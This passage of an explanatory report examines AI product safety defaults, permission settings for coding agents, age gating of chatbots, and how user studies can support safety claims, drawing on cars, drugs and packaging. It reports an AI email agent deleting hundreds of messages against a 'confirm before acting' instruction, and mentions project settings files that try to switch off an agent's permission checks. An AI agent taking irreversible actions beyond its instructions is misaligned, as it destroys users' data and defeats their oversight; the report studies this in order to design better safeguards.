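In the flagged sessions Anthropic examined, serious unrequested harm was less common with automated review (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). Anthropic had a model grade each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was, and again on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious from a score of 7, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Automated review had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

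Users chose their own mode rather than being randomly assigned one. People who turned on a new feature may have been more skilled, or may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful (invented figures), and the systems flagged all the harmful ones. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 automated sessions, perhaps because those ran longer and gave the systems more to react to, the rate would be 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. This may not have happened, but the published figures don't rule it out. Anthropic could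 settle the question by randomly assigning new accounts to one mode or the other and grading a random sample of all their sessions.

### When users switch protection off

A strict default protects only the people who keep it. Anthropic's figures from June 2026 show how many Claude Code users had loosened theirs:

| Change to the permission settings | Share |
|---|---|
| Users with a rule approving any shell command | 5% |
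| Users with a rule that in practice does the same, such as approving any Python script | another 43% |
| Users who had ever bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that began with permissions bypassed | 25% |

The share of users with a rule approving shell commands in advance was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of sessions began with the setting that bypasses permissions turned on, even though it has "dangerously" in its name and users have to accept a warning the first time they turn it on. Some of these sessions were probably harmless, since Anthropic advises using the setting in isolated environments where the agent can't damage anything important.

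People ignore most default settings, but the prompts interrupted these users so often that they had a reason to get rid of them. A milder default can therefore protect more people than a strict one. Automated review caught 89% of the planted commands. If a quarter of sessions still bypassed it and dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions, it would stop about 67% of those commands (0.75 × 0.89), far more than people caught when every prompt was in place.

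The new default fixes part of the problem by ignoring the broadest rules while automated review is on. It does less for people who had already chosen a different starting mode. They may be asked once whether to switch, and if they decline, they keep their old setting. Respecting an earlier choice is reasonable, but it makes a new default least likely to help the users who had given up the most protection.

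### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, let an agent called OpenClaw work on her email. Its developers advertise it for clearing inboxes, so she was using it as intended. She had told it to "confirm before acting", as she recalled in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), but it began deleting messages without asking. She tried and failed to stop it from her phone, then ran to the computer that hosted it.

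Accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. Dataconomy reports more than 200, OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says hundreds, and Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) says the entire inbox. Yue had first tried the agent in a test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent lost her original instruction while processing it. She called it a "rookie mistake".

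Yue knew as much about AI safety as almost any user, and she was watching closely enough to notice the problem at once. But her protection was just an instruction in the conversation. An agent can hold only a limited amount of text at a time, so during a long task it may compress or drop older messages, including the one telling it to ask first. Claude Code has a related weakness. Its reviewing model enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but Anthropic warns that the model can lose them when the software condenses a long session. To guarantee a limit, the user has to write a blocking rule, which the software stores separately.

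Several defaults could have limited the damage without any instruction from Yue. The email connection could have moved deleted messages to a bin the agent had no permission to empty. The connection could also have paused after the first 20 deletions, or required a confirmation the agent could not skip. A stop button that worked from her phone would also have helped, but only because she was watching.

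One dramatic accident doesn't show how common such losses are. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters*, lists that accident with several others and warns that they may be cherry-picked exceptions among many cases in which AI helped. Of the three German computer repair shops Kayser-Bril asked, two had seen no customers who had followed bad advice from a chatbot, and one had seen several.

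### Which defaults users should be able to change

Critics object that protective defaults are paternalistic, because the maker decides what is good for people who haven't asked for help, and that they slow down skilled users. The usual reply is that users can change a default. For example, a Claude Code user who prefers manual approval can switch to it with a keystroke.

How much choice a default leaves people depends on how easy it is to opt out. Chile used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card. Jachimowicz and colleagues recount that it later required a notarized statement. Donation was the default under both rules, but the second left people much less choice. If people also keep a default because they take it as advice, its maker has some responsibility for whether the advice is good.

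Another weakness of the paternalism objection is that a product has to do something when the user makes no choice. Shipping an agent that can delete everything is also its maker's decision. The maker could require every user to choose during setup, which works when people understand the options, as most do with organ donation. But an untrained user asked to choose between "sandboxed" and "full access" is likely to guess.

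The complaint about speed is stronger, since one setting has to serve both a novice and an engineer who runs the same safe command 50 times a day. The maker can start everyone on the cautious setting and let people loosen it for a single command, folder or session. A broad, permanent exemption is riskier because people forget about it. Someone who bypasses all checks for a harmless experiment in March may still be bypassing them in June, when the agent has access to their work.

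Users should be able to change a default when the harm would fall mainly on them, when they could recover from it, and when they may have good reasons to want something else. Examples are a chatbot's memory and an agent's permission to edit a backed-up folder. The case for a fixed setting is stronger when the harm would be irreversible or would fall on people who had no say, such as colleagues whose files an agent overwrites. Browsers already make this distinction. If a website's settings require the browser to use only secure connections, a security warning about that site has no button for continuing anyway.

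Even a default that users can change needs protection against being changed by the wrong person. A programmer who downloads someone else's project also downloads its settings files, which could set Claude Code to skip all permission checks. Claude Code ignores that setting when it comes from a project's files, so only the user or their organisation can make it start in that mode.

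## Limiting capabilities by user, context and condition

In capability gating, a maker offers a function only to certain users, in certain places or under certain conditions. Claude Code's rule that a downloaded file can't make it skip its checks is a small example. Users can change a default whenever they like, but they can get past a gate only by meeting its condition, such as being 18 or having passed a test.

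In the formula for expected harms, gating lowers the number of uses. It does the most good when it removes the uses in which nobody would catch a mistake. In an earlier example, a tenth of 100,000 hazards reached people who caught 95% of them, and the rest reached people who caught 5%, which left 86,000 harms. Suppose a gate turned away four-fifths of the second group and, by mistake, a tenth of the first. Only 17,550 harms would remain, with no change to the model or to anyone's attention. But the maker has to be able to tell the two groups apart, and it has four main ways to try:

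| Condition | What the maker measures | Example of what it withholds | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity or age | Documents, a face or patterns of use | Romantic role-play for minors | Minors pass as adults and adults lose functions |
| Shown knowledge | Answers to a test | Supervised self-driving | People forget, or know the rule and break it |
| Place or task | Location or type of request | Hands-free driving away from motorways | The hazard occurs inside the permitted area |
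| Track record | Past results of the user or the system | Prescribing without a doctor's prior approval | The past cases were too few or too easy |

### How chatbot companies estimate age

Character.AI, the company that Sewell Setzer's mother sued, announced in October 2025 that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. Fortune (2025) reports that the company first capped these chats at two hours a day and planned to lower the cap until the ban took full effect on 25 November. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists the ban as in force.

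Character.AI uses its own model to find minors by estimating age from a person's interactions and other data, according to Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025). eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company combines this model with other companies' verification tools. Child safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes questions about how well the age checks would work.

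OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT but changes what it does for them. In January 2026, OpenAI said its age-prediction model uses the age of the account, when its owner is usually active, how they use it and what age they have given. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics they talk about. Since August, the company has moved anyone it believes to be under 18 into a separate mode, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which may reduce gore, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role-play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. According to Android Authority, OpenAI treats users as minors if the model can't determine their age.

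Adults whom the model mistakes for teenagers can stay in the teenage mode or prove their age to an outside company, Persona. Depending on the country, Persona requires a live selfie, a government ID or both. Misjudged adults therefore lose less at OpenAI than at Character.AI, where they lose the product's main function.

The limited evidence on accuracy is not encouraging. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's age-detection system mistook roughly 12% of minors for adults, when about 100 million minors were using ChatGPT each week. That error rate mattered more because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" with erotic content, which it has since postponed indefinitely. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite error, with adults stuck in the teenage mode.

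Testers at the American charity Common Sense Media registered ChatGPT accounts as adults and used them over many days for its Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026. None of the accounts switched to the teenage mode, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A direct statement of age is about the clearest clue a user can give, though real teenagers might do more to reveal their age, since testers may not behave much like 13-year-olds in other respects.

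### Choosing between two errors

Companies can usually reduce one of these errors only by making more of the other. Take an invented chatbot with 100 million users, 10 million of them minors, and a classifier that detects 90% of the minors and clears 95% of the adults. It misses 1 million minors and restricts 4.5 million adults. Since it also correctly restricts 9 million minors, a third of everyone it restricts is an adult. The table adds a stricter and a more lenient setting, also invented:

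| Minors detected | Adults cleared | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults as a share of those restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 99% | 2.5 million | 0.9 million | 11% |
| 90% | 95% | 1 million | 4.5 million | 33% |
| 97% | 85% | 0.3 million | 13.5 million | 58% |

Adults outnumber minors nine to one here, so a small error rate among adults still affects millions of people. Going from the middle row to the bottom row restricts about 13 more adults for each additional minor detected. That may be acceptable if the adults lose only romantic role-play and can get it back with a selfie, but it would be much harder to defend if they lost medical advice.

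The million missed minors, a tenth of the total, also differ from the rest. They gave a false date of birth and write like adults, and some will be looking for exactly what the company withholds.

Estimating age from a selfie can't reliably show whether someone close to 18 is an adult. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial age estimation in 2024, the best algorithm was wrong by about three years on average, even on visa photographs. A company could treat people as adults only if they look at least 21, but it would then have to ask many young adults for a document proving their age.

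### A two-question driving quiz

Dutch drivers have to pass a test before they first switch on Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Stumpf's *Tesla Drivers Must Pass A Quiz To Enable FSD In Europe* describes a tutorial on the car's screen that explains the buttons and how to tell when the system is active. At the end, the driver picks the image that shows the system active, then answers whether they are responsible for operating the car safely while it is on. The tutorial helps Tesla meet a United Nations regulation that requires carmakers to educate drivers so they don't misunderstand or overestimate such systems.

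The first question has some value, because when a driver wrongly believes that the car is steering, nobody is steering it. The second is easy to pass, because a guess would be right half the time and almost anyone can tell which answer the car company wants.

FIA Region I (2020), which represents European motoring clubs, surveyed more than 9,000 drivers in six countries. Most had received no training in their cars' assistance systems and relied instead on the seller, the manual or trial and error.

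But a quiz on the first day can show that the driver knew the rule then, and it is very weak evidence about attention in the sixth month. The Ford driver who crashed in San Antonio would surely have answered both questions correctly. A maker has to keep measuring attention to support a claim about it.

According to the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, sensors in the Dutch cars also check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. A driver who is persistently inattentive temporarily loses the system. This second restriction depends on the driver's behavior during the trip, like the lockouts in some American cars. It matters far more for safety than the quiz, but outsiders can't judge how good it is. The European Transport Safety Council, ETSC, asked RDW to describe the monitoring publicly, including how the car decides that hands are available.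 It also asked RDW to publish its evidence that the system improves safety beyond the emergency braking and lane keeping that EU cars must already have. Popa reports that the assessment has been confidential since Tesla requested confidentiality in 2024.

Five other countries had nonetheless accepted the Dutch certificate by September without testing the system themselves. Auto Bild's *Wann entscheidet die EU über Teslas assistiertes Fahren?* reports that seven EU countries now allow the system. Member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), which uses the product's new name, Tesla Assisted Driving.

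A more useful knowledge test would cover specific limits, such as whether the car can stop for a stationary vehicle at night, and drivers would retake it after a few months.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A regulator can also let an AI do one narrow task and widen its freedom as results come in. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced a Utah pilot in which an AI may issue a patient's first prescription for acne. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), the patient verifies their identity, gives consent, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

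According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe tablets, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The software blocks minors, pregnant or breastfeeding patients and severe cases, or passes them to a human. These limits don't require the patient to know anything about acne drugs. A wrong choice among the permitted treatments could still irritate someone's skin or leave their acne untreated, but it is unlikely to do much worse.

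Doctors review less as the pilot goes on:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a human |

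To reach the next stage, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

A hundred patients can't establish very much. If the doctors agreed with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the AI's true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere between about 89% and 98%. If none of the 100 patients had a serious event, the true rate of such events could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With none in 500, it could be as high as 0.6%. This uncertainty hardly matters for acne creams, because doctors already have decades of evidence that they rarely cause serious harm. If Utah applied the same thresholds to a blood thinner, a possible 3% rate of serious events would be frightening.

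The timing of the review also changes after the first stage. Two doctors who approve a prescription beforehand can stop a mistake, while a doctor who reads the file a week later can correct the treatment and spot a pattern, but the patient may have been using the wrong cream for days. A sample may also miss the pattern. If ten of a month's prescriptions were bad and none led to a complaint, a 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

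Utah has dealt with some of this sensibly. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every prescription, even if the AI's earlier results were good. The state also tightened its agreement with another company, Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Doctronic could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions of any kind. It now needs 250 within each group of medicines, so prescriptions in an easy group no longer count toward lighter review in another.

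The state medical board has still raised concerns about how the prescribing pilots are supervised. The Utah Office of AI Policy's 12-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla's terms of service from excluding the company's liability for physical or medical harm from the AI's output.

Access can depend on the user's track record instead of the system's. When Tesla first widened access to its Full Self-Driving beta in October 2021, it began with owners who had a perfect "Safety Score". The score counted things like hard braking, sharp turns and following too closely, so it mostly measured how well people drove by themselves. The beta required a different skill, supervising a car that was driving. Tesla lowered the required score over the following year, and in November 2022 it opened the beta to any North American buyer who asked.

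### When the user may be the hazard

AI companies also restrict functions to protect other people from the user. A model that finds software flaws helps both engineers who fix them and criminals who exploit them. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that lets people who do defensive security work verify their identity and use its models with fewer obstacles. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar biology programme that gives vetted customers in fields such as biodefence less restricted versions of the model.

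These programmes resemble age checks, but they aim to prevent misuse rather than protect the user, which almost reverses the reasoning. Expertise is a reason to grant access when the aim is to protect users, because an expert is more likely to recognise a bad answer, but it can also make a person who misuses the system more dangerous. An adult can also reasonably accept a risk to themselves, but not a risk to other people, such as patients whose hospital runs the software they attack.

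The tolerable error rate also depends on how much harm a failure could cause. Suppose, hypothetically, that a million people apply for access, 100 of them mean harm, and vetting rejects 90% of those, so ten get in. Ten failures in a million would be excellent for a gate that protects people from bad advice about their own acne, but even one might be too many if the function helped someone make a dangerous virus. Identity checks don't reveal intentions, though they do make people who misuse the function easier to trace.

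A safety case should argue for the two purposes separately, because verifying who has access is not evidence that those people will catch the system's mistakes.

### Bottle caps and no-fly zones

Makers of physical products have restricted access to dangerous functions for decades, and the effect has been measured for medicine bottles. The United States began requiring child-resistant packaging for various household poisons and medicines in the early 1970s. The cap requires a combination of movements, such as pushing down while turning, that most small children can't manage, so it doesn't need to identify the user.

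Regulators set limits on both kinds of error for child-resistant packages and test them on people. Children aged about three and a half to four get five minutes to open the package. Those who fail watch an adult open it, then get another five minutes. At least 80% of the children must still be unable to open it. In a separate test, at least 90% of adults aged 50 to 70 must be able to open the package and close it properly. A regulator could set the same two kinds of limit for a model that predicts age.

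Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the agency that enforces the packaging rule, estimated in *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs* (1996) that child-resistant caps cut young children's deaths from swallowing oral prescription drugs by up to 45%, or about 460 deaths from 1974 to 1992. He had to estimate how many children would have died without the caps, at a time when such deaths were falling anyway.

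W. Kip Viscusi had reached a much less favourable conclusion in *The Lulling Effect* (1984). He found no clear evidence that the caps had reduced aspirin poisonings, and he found an unexplained rise in poisonings from other painkillers. He suggested that parents had become less careful, or had left bottles open because the caps were a nuisance. The share of poisonings that involved open bottles rose from 41% in 1972 to 49% in 1978. The two findings can both be true, because Viscusi counted poisonings in the first few years and Rodgers counted deaths over nearly two decades. The caps probably saved many lives, though some parents probably relied on them too much.

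For more than a decade, DJI, the largest drone manufacturer, used satellite positioning to keep its drones out of restricted areas, such as those around major airports. This prevented beginners who had never heard of airspace rules from breaking the most important ones by accident.

In January 2025 DJI removed geofencing in the United States. Its app now shows the aviation regulator's restricted zones and a warning that the pilot can dismiss. DJI argued that the law makes pilots responsible for where they fly, that the regulator had never required geofencing, and that the old system had delayed pilots who had permission to fly in these areas. It added that drones now broadcast an identification signal, which helps the authorities find offenders. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that the change would matter most for pilots who know least about airspace restrictions.

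DJI's reasons are fair to professionals, but they assume a trained and attentive operator, an assumption that geofencing had made unnecessary. The old system had gaps too. Four days before the announcement, while geofencing was still in place, a small DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over the Los Angeles wildfires and put it out of action. The withdrawal also shows how easily a company can remove a voluntary software restriction. DJI did it with an app update, whereas a pharmacy can't drop child-resistant caps on the grounds that parents are responsible for their children's safety.

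### Privacy, exclusion and false security

A company has to examine every user to find the minors. OpenAI's model analyzes the topics and timing of users' conversations, including those of adults it never restricts. If four-fifths of the 4.5 million wrongly restricted adults in the example chose to verify their age, 3.6 million people would send a selfie or an ID to Persona, an outside contractor. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI says it never receives them. These safeguards help, but in 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them to appeal decisions about their age. A company can reduce the need for documents by restricting only the functions that warrant it.

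Limits also exclude people who would benefit. Nolla's AI can't treat anyone under 18, although acne is most common among teenagers. A 16-year-old can still see a doctor, so the main drawbacks are the expense and the wait. People excluded from other products may have no alternative. OpenAI quotes a mathematics teacher who argues that many students have nobody at home to help with homework, which is a good reason to offer teenagers a restricted chatbot rather than none.

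Some users whom a company turns away will go to a less careful one. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), by Lang and colleagues, examined American states that required pornography sites to check ages. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest one that didn't rose by 48%. The study measured searches rather than visits, and most of the people searching were presumably adults who disliked the checks. Still, if a chatbot company excluded minors and a fifth of them moved to a product five times as dangerous, the total harm would be the same as before, even if the other four-fifths came to no harm. This is an argument for rules that cover every company, and for leaving teenagers something they want to use.

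The hardest objection to answer is that a gate can create false security even when nobody evades it. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which takes some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s after more than 4,000 test prompts. With the teenage mode on, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary. Testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parent got no alert. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of such conversations. OpenAI had promised notifications only "in limited high-risk situations", but a parent who has linked the accounts may reasonably assume that no alerts means nothing is wrong.

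Viscusi's finding about open bottles suggests that parents may become less careful once the teenage mode is on. A mother who used to ask her son what he talked about with ChatGPT may stop asking. If she would have noticed more problems than the alerts catch, he is now less safe. A company can't detect this by testing its classifier, because the change is in the mother's behavior. It can at least tell her how often the alerts fail and how many teenagers it mistakes for adults.

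## Testing a safety claim on the people who will use the product

A company has to study parents to find out whether they relax once a teenage mode is on. A test of the model alone estimates only the hazard rate in the formula for expected harms, and only for the questions in the test. Real users may describe their problem badly, as volunteers did in the British trial of medical chatbots, and the test can't show how many wrong answers users would catch.

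Drug companies and carmakers have worked on this problem for decades. Both recruit members of the public and record what they do.

### Medicines without a prescription

A company that wants to sell a drug without a prescription in the United States has to show that people can use it safely without a doctor. The label takes over much of the doctor's job, and the law requires wording that ordinary people are likely to read and understand "under customary conditions of purchase and use". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may ask for up to three kinds of study:

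| Study | What participants do | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Label comprehension | Answer questions about imaginary patients | Misunderstanding an important instruction |
| Self-selection | Decide whether the drug is suitable for themselves | Choosing a drug they should avoid, or rejecting one they could take |
| Actual use | Take the drug at home, unsupervised | Taking too much, taking it for too long or ignoring a warning |

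FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends recruiting the general public, whether or not they want the drug, and excluding almost no one who can read English. It also recommends including people with low literacy and testing reading ability directly, because years of schooling are a poor guide to it. One sample question is how many teaspoons to give an eight-year-old of a stated weight. Another is whether a pregnant woman may take the drug. A guess at that one would be right half the time, so the interviewer then asks an open question to check the answer, a step missing from the Dutch quiz for Tesla drivers.

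Before the study, the company chooses the most important messages and sets a target for the percentage of people who answer correctly about each one. A result meets the target only if the lower limit of its 95% confidence interval is above the target. If the target is 90% and 276 of 300 people (92%) answer correctly, the study fails because the lower limit is only about 88%.

People can understand a label and still misapply it to themselves, so a self-selection study asks them about their own health. Imagine a drug that diabetics must not take, tested on 1,000 people, 100 of whom have diabetes (all the numbers are invented):

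| | Can take the drug | Must not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the drug | 850 | 30 |
| Rejected the drug | 50 | 70 |

Overall, 92% of people chose correctly. Among those who chose the drug, 97% were right to do so. But only 70% of the diabetics, whom the warning is meant to protect, chose correctly. FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) allows companies to use any of these three measures, depending on the main concern, but they have to choose before the study starts. It also recommends recruiting extra people who shouldn't take the drug if a general sample may contain too few of them.

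Companies can excuse some mistakes if they define the acceptable excuses beforehand. For example, a 54-year-old may choose a drug labelled for people aged 55 and over and explain that they turn 55 next month. The interviewer asks a neutral question, such as "Why do you say that?", to avoid suggesting an excuse.

The FDA warns that neither of these studies predicts what people will do with the drug. An actual-use study comes closer, because participants take the product home and use it for weeks or months, but researchers still need a reliable record of their behaviour. In 2023 the FDA approved Opill, the first daily contraceptive pill sold without a prescription in the United States. Before the approval, FDA reviewers found that almost 30% of participants in the actual-use study had reported taking more pills than they had received. An AI company can log what people do on the screen, which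 is more reliable than a diary, but it can't log what they do off the screen, such as how much medicine they measure out.

Since May 2025, a drug company has been able to propose an "additional condition for nonprescription use", an extra step that the customer must complete, such as a questionnaire that checks whether the drug is suitable. FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) explains that this route is for drugs whose label alone can't give people all the information they need to choose or use them correctly. This route could let companies sell some drugs for chronic conditions without a prescription.

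The extra step is a form of capability gating, and it can fail if a customer gives false answers or buys the drug for someone else. FDA's *7 Things to Know About the Nonprescription Drug Product* tells people not to take such a drug without completing the step, even if a relative bought it, so the protection still partly depends on people following a sentence on the packet. The FDA has not yet approved any drug with an additional condition, so nobody knows how well this works.

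### Controllability in cars

Carmakers rate their assumptions about how well people can respond to a fault. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning car electronics, engineers rate each hazard on three scales. Severity is how badly it could hurt someone, exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and controllability is how well the people involved could avoid harm by reacting in time. Together, the ratings determine how strict the engineering has to be, from level A to level D.

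For a potentially fatal hazard in a common driving situation, the levels are as follows. The percentages are guide figures from an annex to the standard, and the levels come from the standard's risk table, which NHTSA reproduces in its analysis of a lane-centring system:

| Controllability class | Drivers who can usually avoid harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
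| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Under 90% | D |

A fourth class, C0, covers hazards that are controllable in general. A carmaker that overestimates how well its drivers can control a hazard may build a part to a lower standard than it should.

The driver assumed by the standard is also rather idealised. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes an average driver in suitable condition with standard training, which excludes the drunk driver in Philadelphia. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classes presuppose an attentive driver. NHTSA's analysts accounted for this by assessing partial driving automation twice, once with an engaged driver and once with a disengaged one, and they treated disengagement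 as foreseeable misuse. They cited one estimate that a disengaged driver needs about 0.7 seconds to start steering after an alert, and others that attention takes around ten seconds to return to the road.

To support a C2 rating, carmakers can follow a 2009 European code of practice. They expose ordinary drivers to the fault being rated, in a simulator or on a test track, and need at least 20 valid results, all successful. But by the code's own calculation, 20 successes demonstrate a controllability of only about 85%, and C2 requires at least 90%.

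This can reasonably be defended because the driver is a backup for parts that hardly ever fail. At level D, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one in 100 million hours of operation. With failures that rare, whether 85% or 90% of drivers can cope makes little difference to the total number of crashes. Chatbots give wrong answers far more often, so an equally large error in estimating how often users catch them would matter much more.

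The code also allows experts to judge controllability instead of testing the public. Galaske, Farid and Bengler compared the two in a driving simulator and found no advantage for the experts they studied (*Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*).

### What a perfect score proves

If a share *p* of all users would succeed, the chance that *n* randomly chosen users all succeed is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. With a true rate of 80%, 20 people would all succeed only about 1% of the time, so a perfect score makes 80% hard to believe. The 95% lower bound is the rate at which a perfect score would happen 5% of the time:

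$$p^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Participants, all successful | Lower bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

A carmaker would therefore need 29 successes without a failure to demonstrate the lower limit of C2, and 299 to demonstrate that of C1. With one failure, C1 would require 473 results. The FDA's rule is slightly stricter because it uses the lower end of a two-sided interval. Under that rule, 20 successes out of 20 demonstrate a success rate of only at least 83%.

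Even an excellent study result leaves room for many failures when a product has hundreds of millions of users. Suppose 200 million people each encounter one hazard. If all 299 people in a study caught theirs, as many as 2 million users might still miss it. If all 2,995 people in a larger study did, the number could still be 200,000. These figures assume that the participants are a random sample of the product's users. A study of the company's own engineers would not meet that assumption, however large it was.

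The bound limits how much harm reduction a safety case can attribute to users. Twenty perfect results justify cutting the expected harms to about a seventh, and 299 justify cutting them to a hundredth. Testing a model on a million questions is far easier than putting a million people through a six-week study, so a product that needs a very low rate of harm must get most of the reduction from the model and its automated checks.

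Driverless cars must bring themselves to a safe stop when something fails. Shinde and colleagues propose that a rating of this ability be accepted as evidence only if the company reports the lower confidence bound, the sample size, the definition of failure and the test conditions. Safety claims about users should meet the same standard.

### A study of a chatbot or an agent

The maker of the painkiller chatbot could measure its catch rate by recruiting adults who resemble its customers and letting them download the app in the usual way, with no tutorial. If a researcher explained the app's weaknesses first, the participants would no longer be untrained.

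They would then use the app at home for six weeks. A test on the first day could be badly misleading, since drivers' behaviour changed over a month with partial automation, and testers of a coding agent rejected fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. In the sixth week, each participant would ask the app for a fictional child's dose and measure that amount of coloured water into a syringe. The app would answer with an overdose copied from a mistake the model had made in earlier tests. A phone call would interrupt the participant halfway through, because parents of sick children are often interrupted. If the syringe contained more than the maximum dose on the packet, the participant would have failed to catch the error.

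The researchers have to plant the error because real ones are too rare. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, someone who asks ten questions a week would wait about 19 years on average to see one. Each person should get only one planted error, because after several they would learn to look for more. A comparison group should do the same task with only the packet, to show whether the app makes people worse at it.

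Researchers should not plant a wrong dose in an answer about a child who is really ill. The coloured water avoids that danger, but people may take less care over a fictional child than over their own. Participants would also have to agree beforehand to unannounced tests, which might make them more suspicious. The researchers should tell them about the error immediately afterwards. An agent is easier to test safely, because the software can show a request to delete a folder of family photos and record the user's approval without deleting anything.

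The sample needs enough people from each group at particular risk. If a twentieth of the users have poor eyesight, a random sample of 299 will contain about 15 of them. Even if all 15 succeed, the test shows with 95% confidence only that at least 82% of users with poor eyesight would. The maker should recruit more people from such groups, as drug companies do with people who shouldn't take a drug. For some groups, such as people in a suicidal crisis, planting a hazard would be unethical. A safety case should assume that people in these groups catch no hazards, unless the maker has other good evidence.

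EUCAR (2022), the European carmakers' research association, published a code of practice for cars that drive themselves but sometimes need the driver to take over. Its checklist covers whether developers' samples reflect differences in age, gender and previous experience, and whether developers have considered how drivers adapt to the system over time. Under the code, developers should also check for misuse and for drivers losing their skills after production starts.

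Model updates are a bigger problem for AI companies, because a company may replace a model before a six-week study of it is finished. Repeating the whole study for every small update would be impractical, but the company could rerun the automated tests each time and repeat the user study when an update changes the kinds of mistakes the model makes, how confident its answers sound or what appears on the screen. A large improvement in accuracy should also trigger a new user study, since users may check the model's answers less. The company can repeat the user study less often if its safety case relies less on users.

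### Simulated users, staged release and incident reports

Cheaper methods, such as simulation, can fill some of the gaps between user studies. A language model can play thousands of patients overnight and reveal, for example, that an update has made a chatbot worse at asking about sudden pain. But simulated patients didn't predict where real people failed in the British trial. Because they don't get bored, they may notice errors that an ordinary person would miss. They may also miss errors because the model playing the patient resembles the model under test. Simulations are therefore good for finding hazards, but they can't establish how often real users will catch errors.

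In a staged release, the company offers the product to a small group first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage, but a first stage with no reported harm is weak evidence that the product is safe. Suppose 10,000 people each ask the painkiller chatbot ten questions. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous and the catch rate is 14%, about nine people would come to harm. If each harm had a one in ten chance of reaching the company, the company would have a 42% chance of hearing of none. Early users may also be more confident with technology than later ones.

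Incident reports cover the whole public and can reveal failures that nobody thought to test. Ibrahim and colleagues examined 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, and used three language models to identify those that involved overreliance. The number of these reports has risen as companies have deployed more AI. But such a collection can't provide a rate, because nobody counts the uses that went well or the errors that users caught. It also misses harms that nobody connects to the AI. For example, a parent whose child recovers from a mild overdose may never learn that the chatbot was wrong.

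### Testing the safeguard itself

Some questions about a safeguard don't require members of the public. To find out whether a car notices a distracted driver, a trained tester can pretend to be one. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) describes how to do this with simple props:

- The tester covers the driver-facing camera with foil, both before and after switching on the automation.
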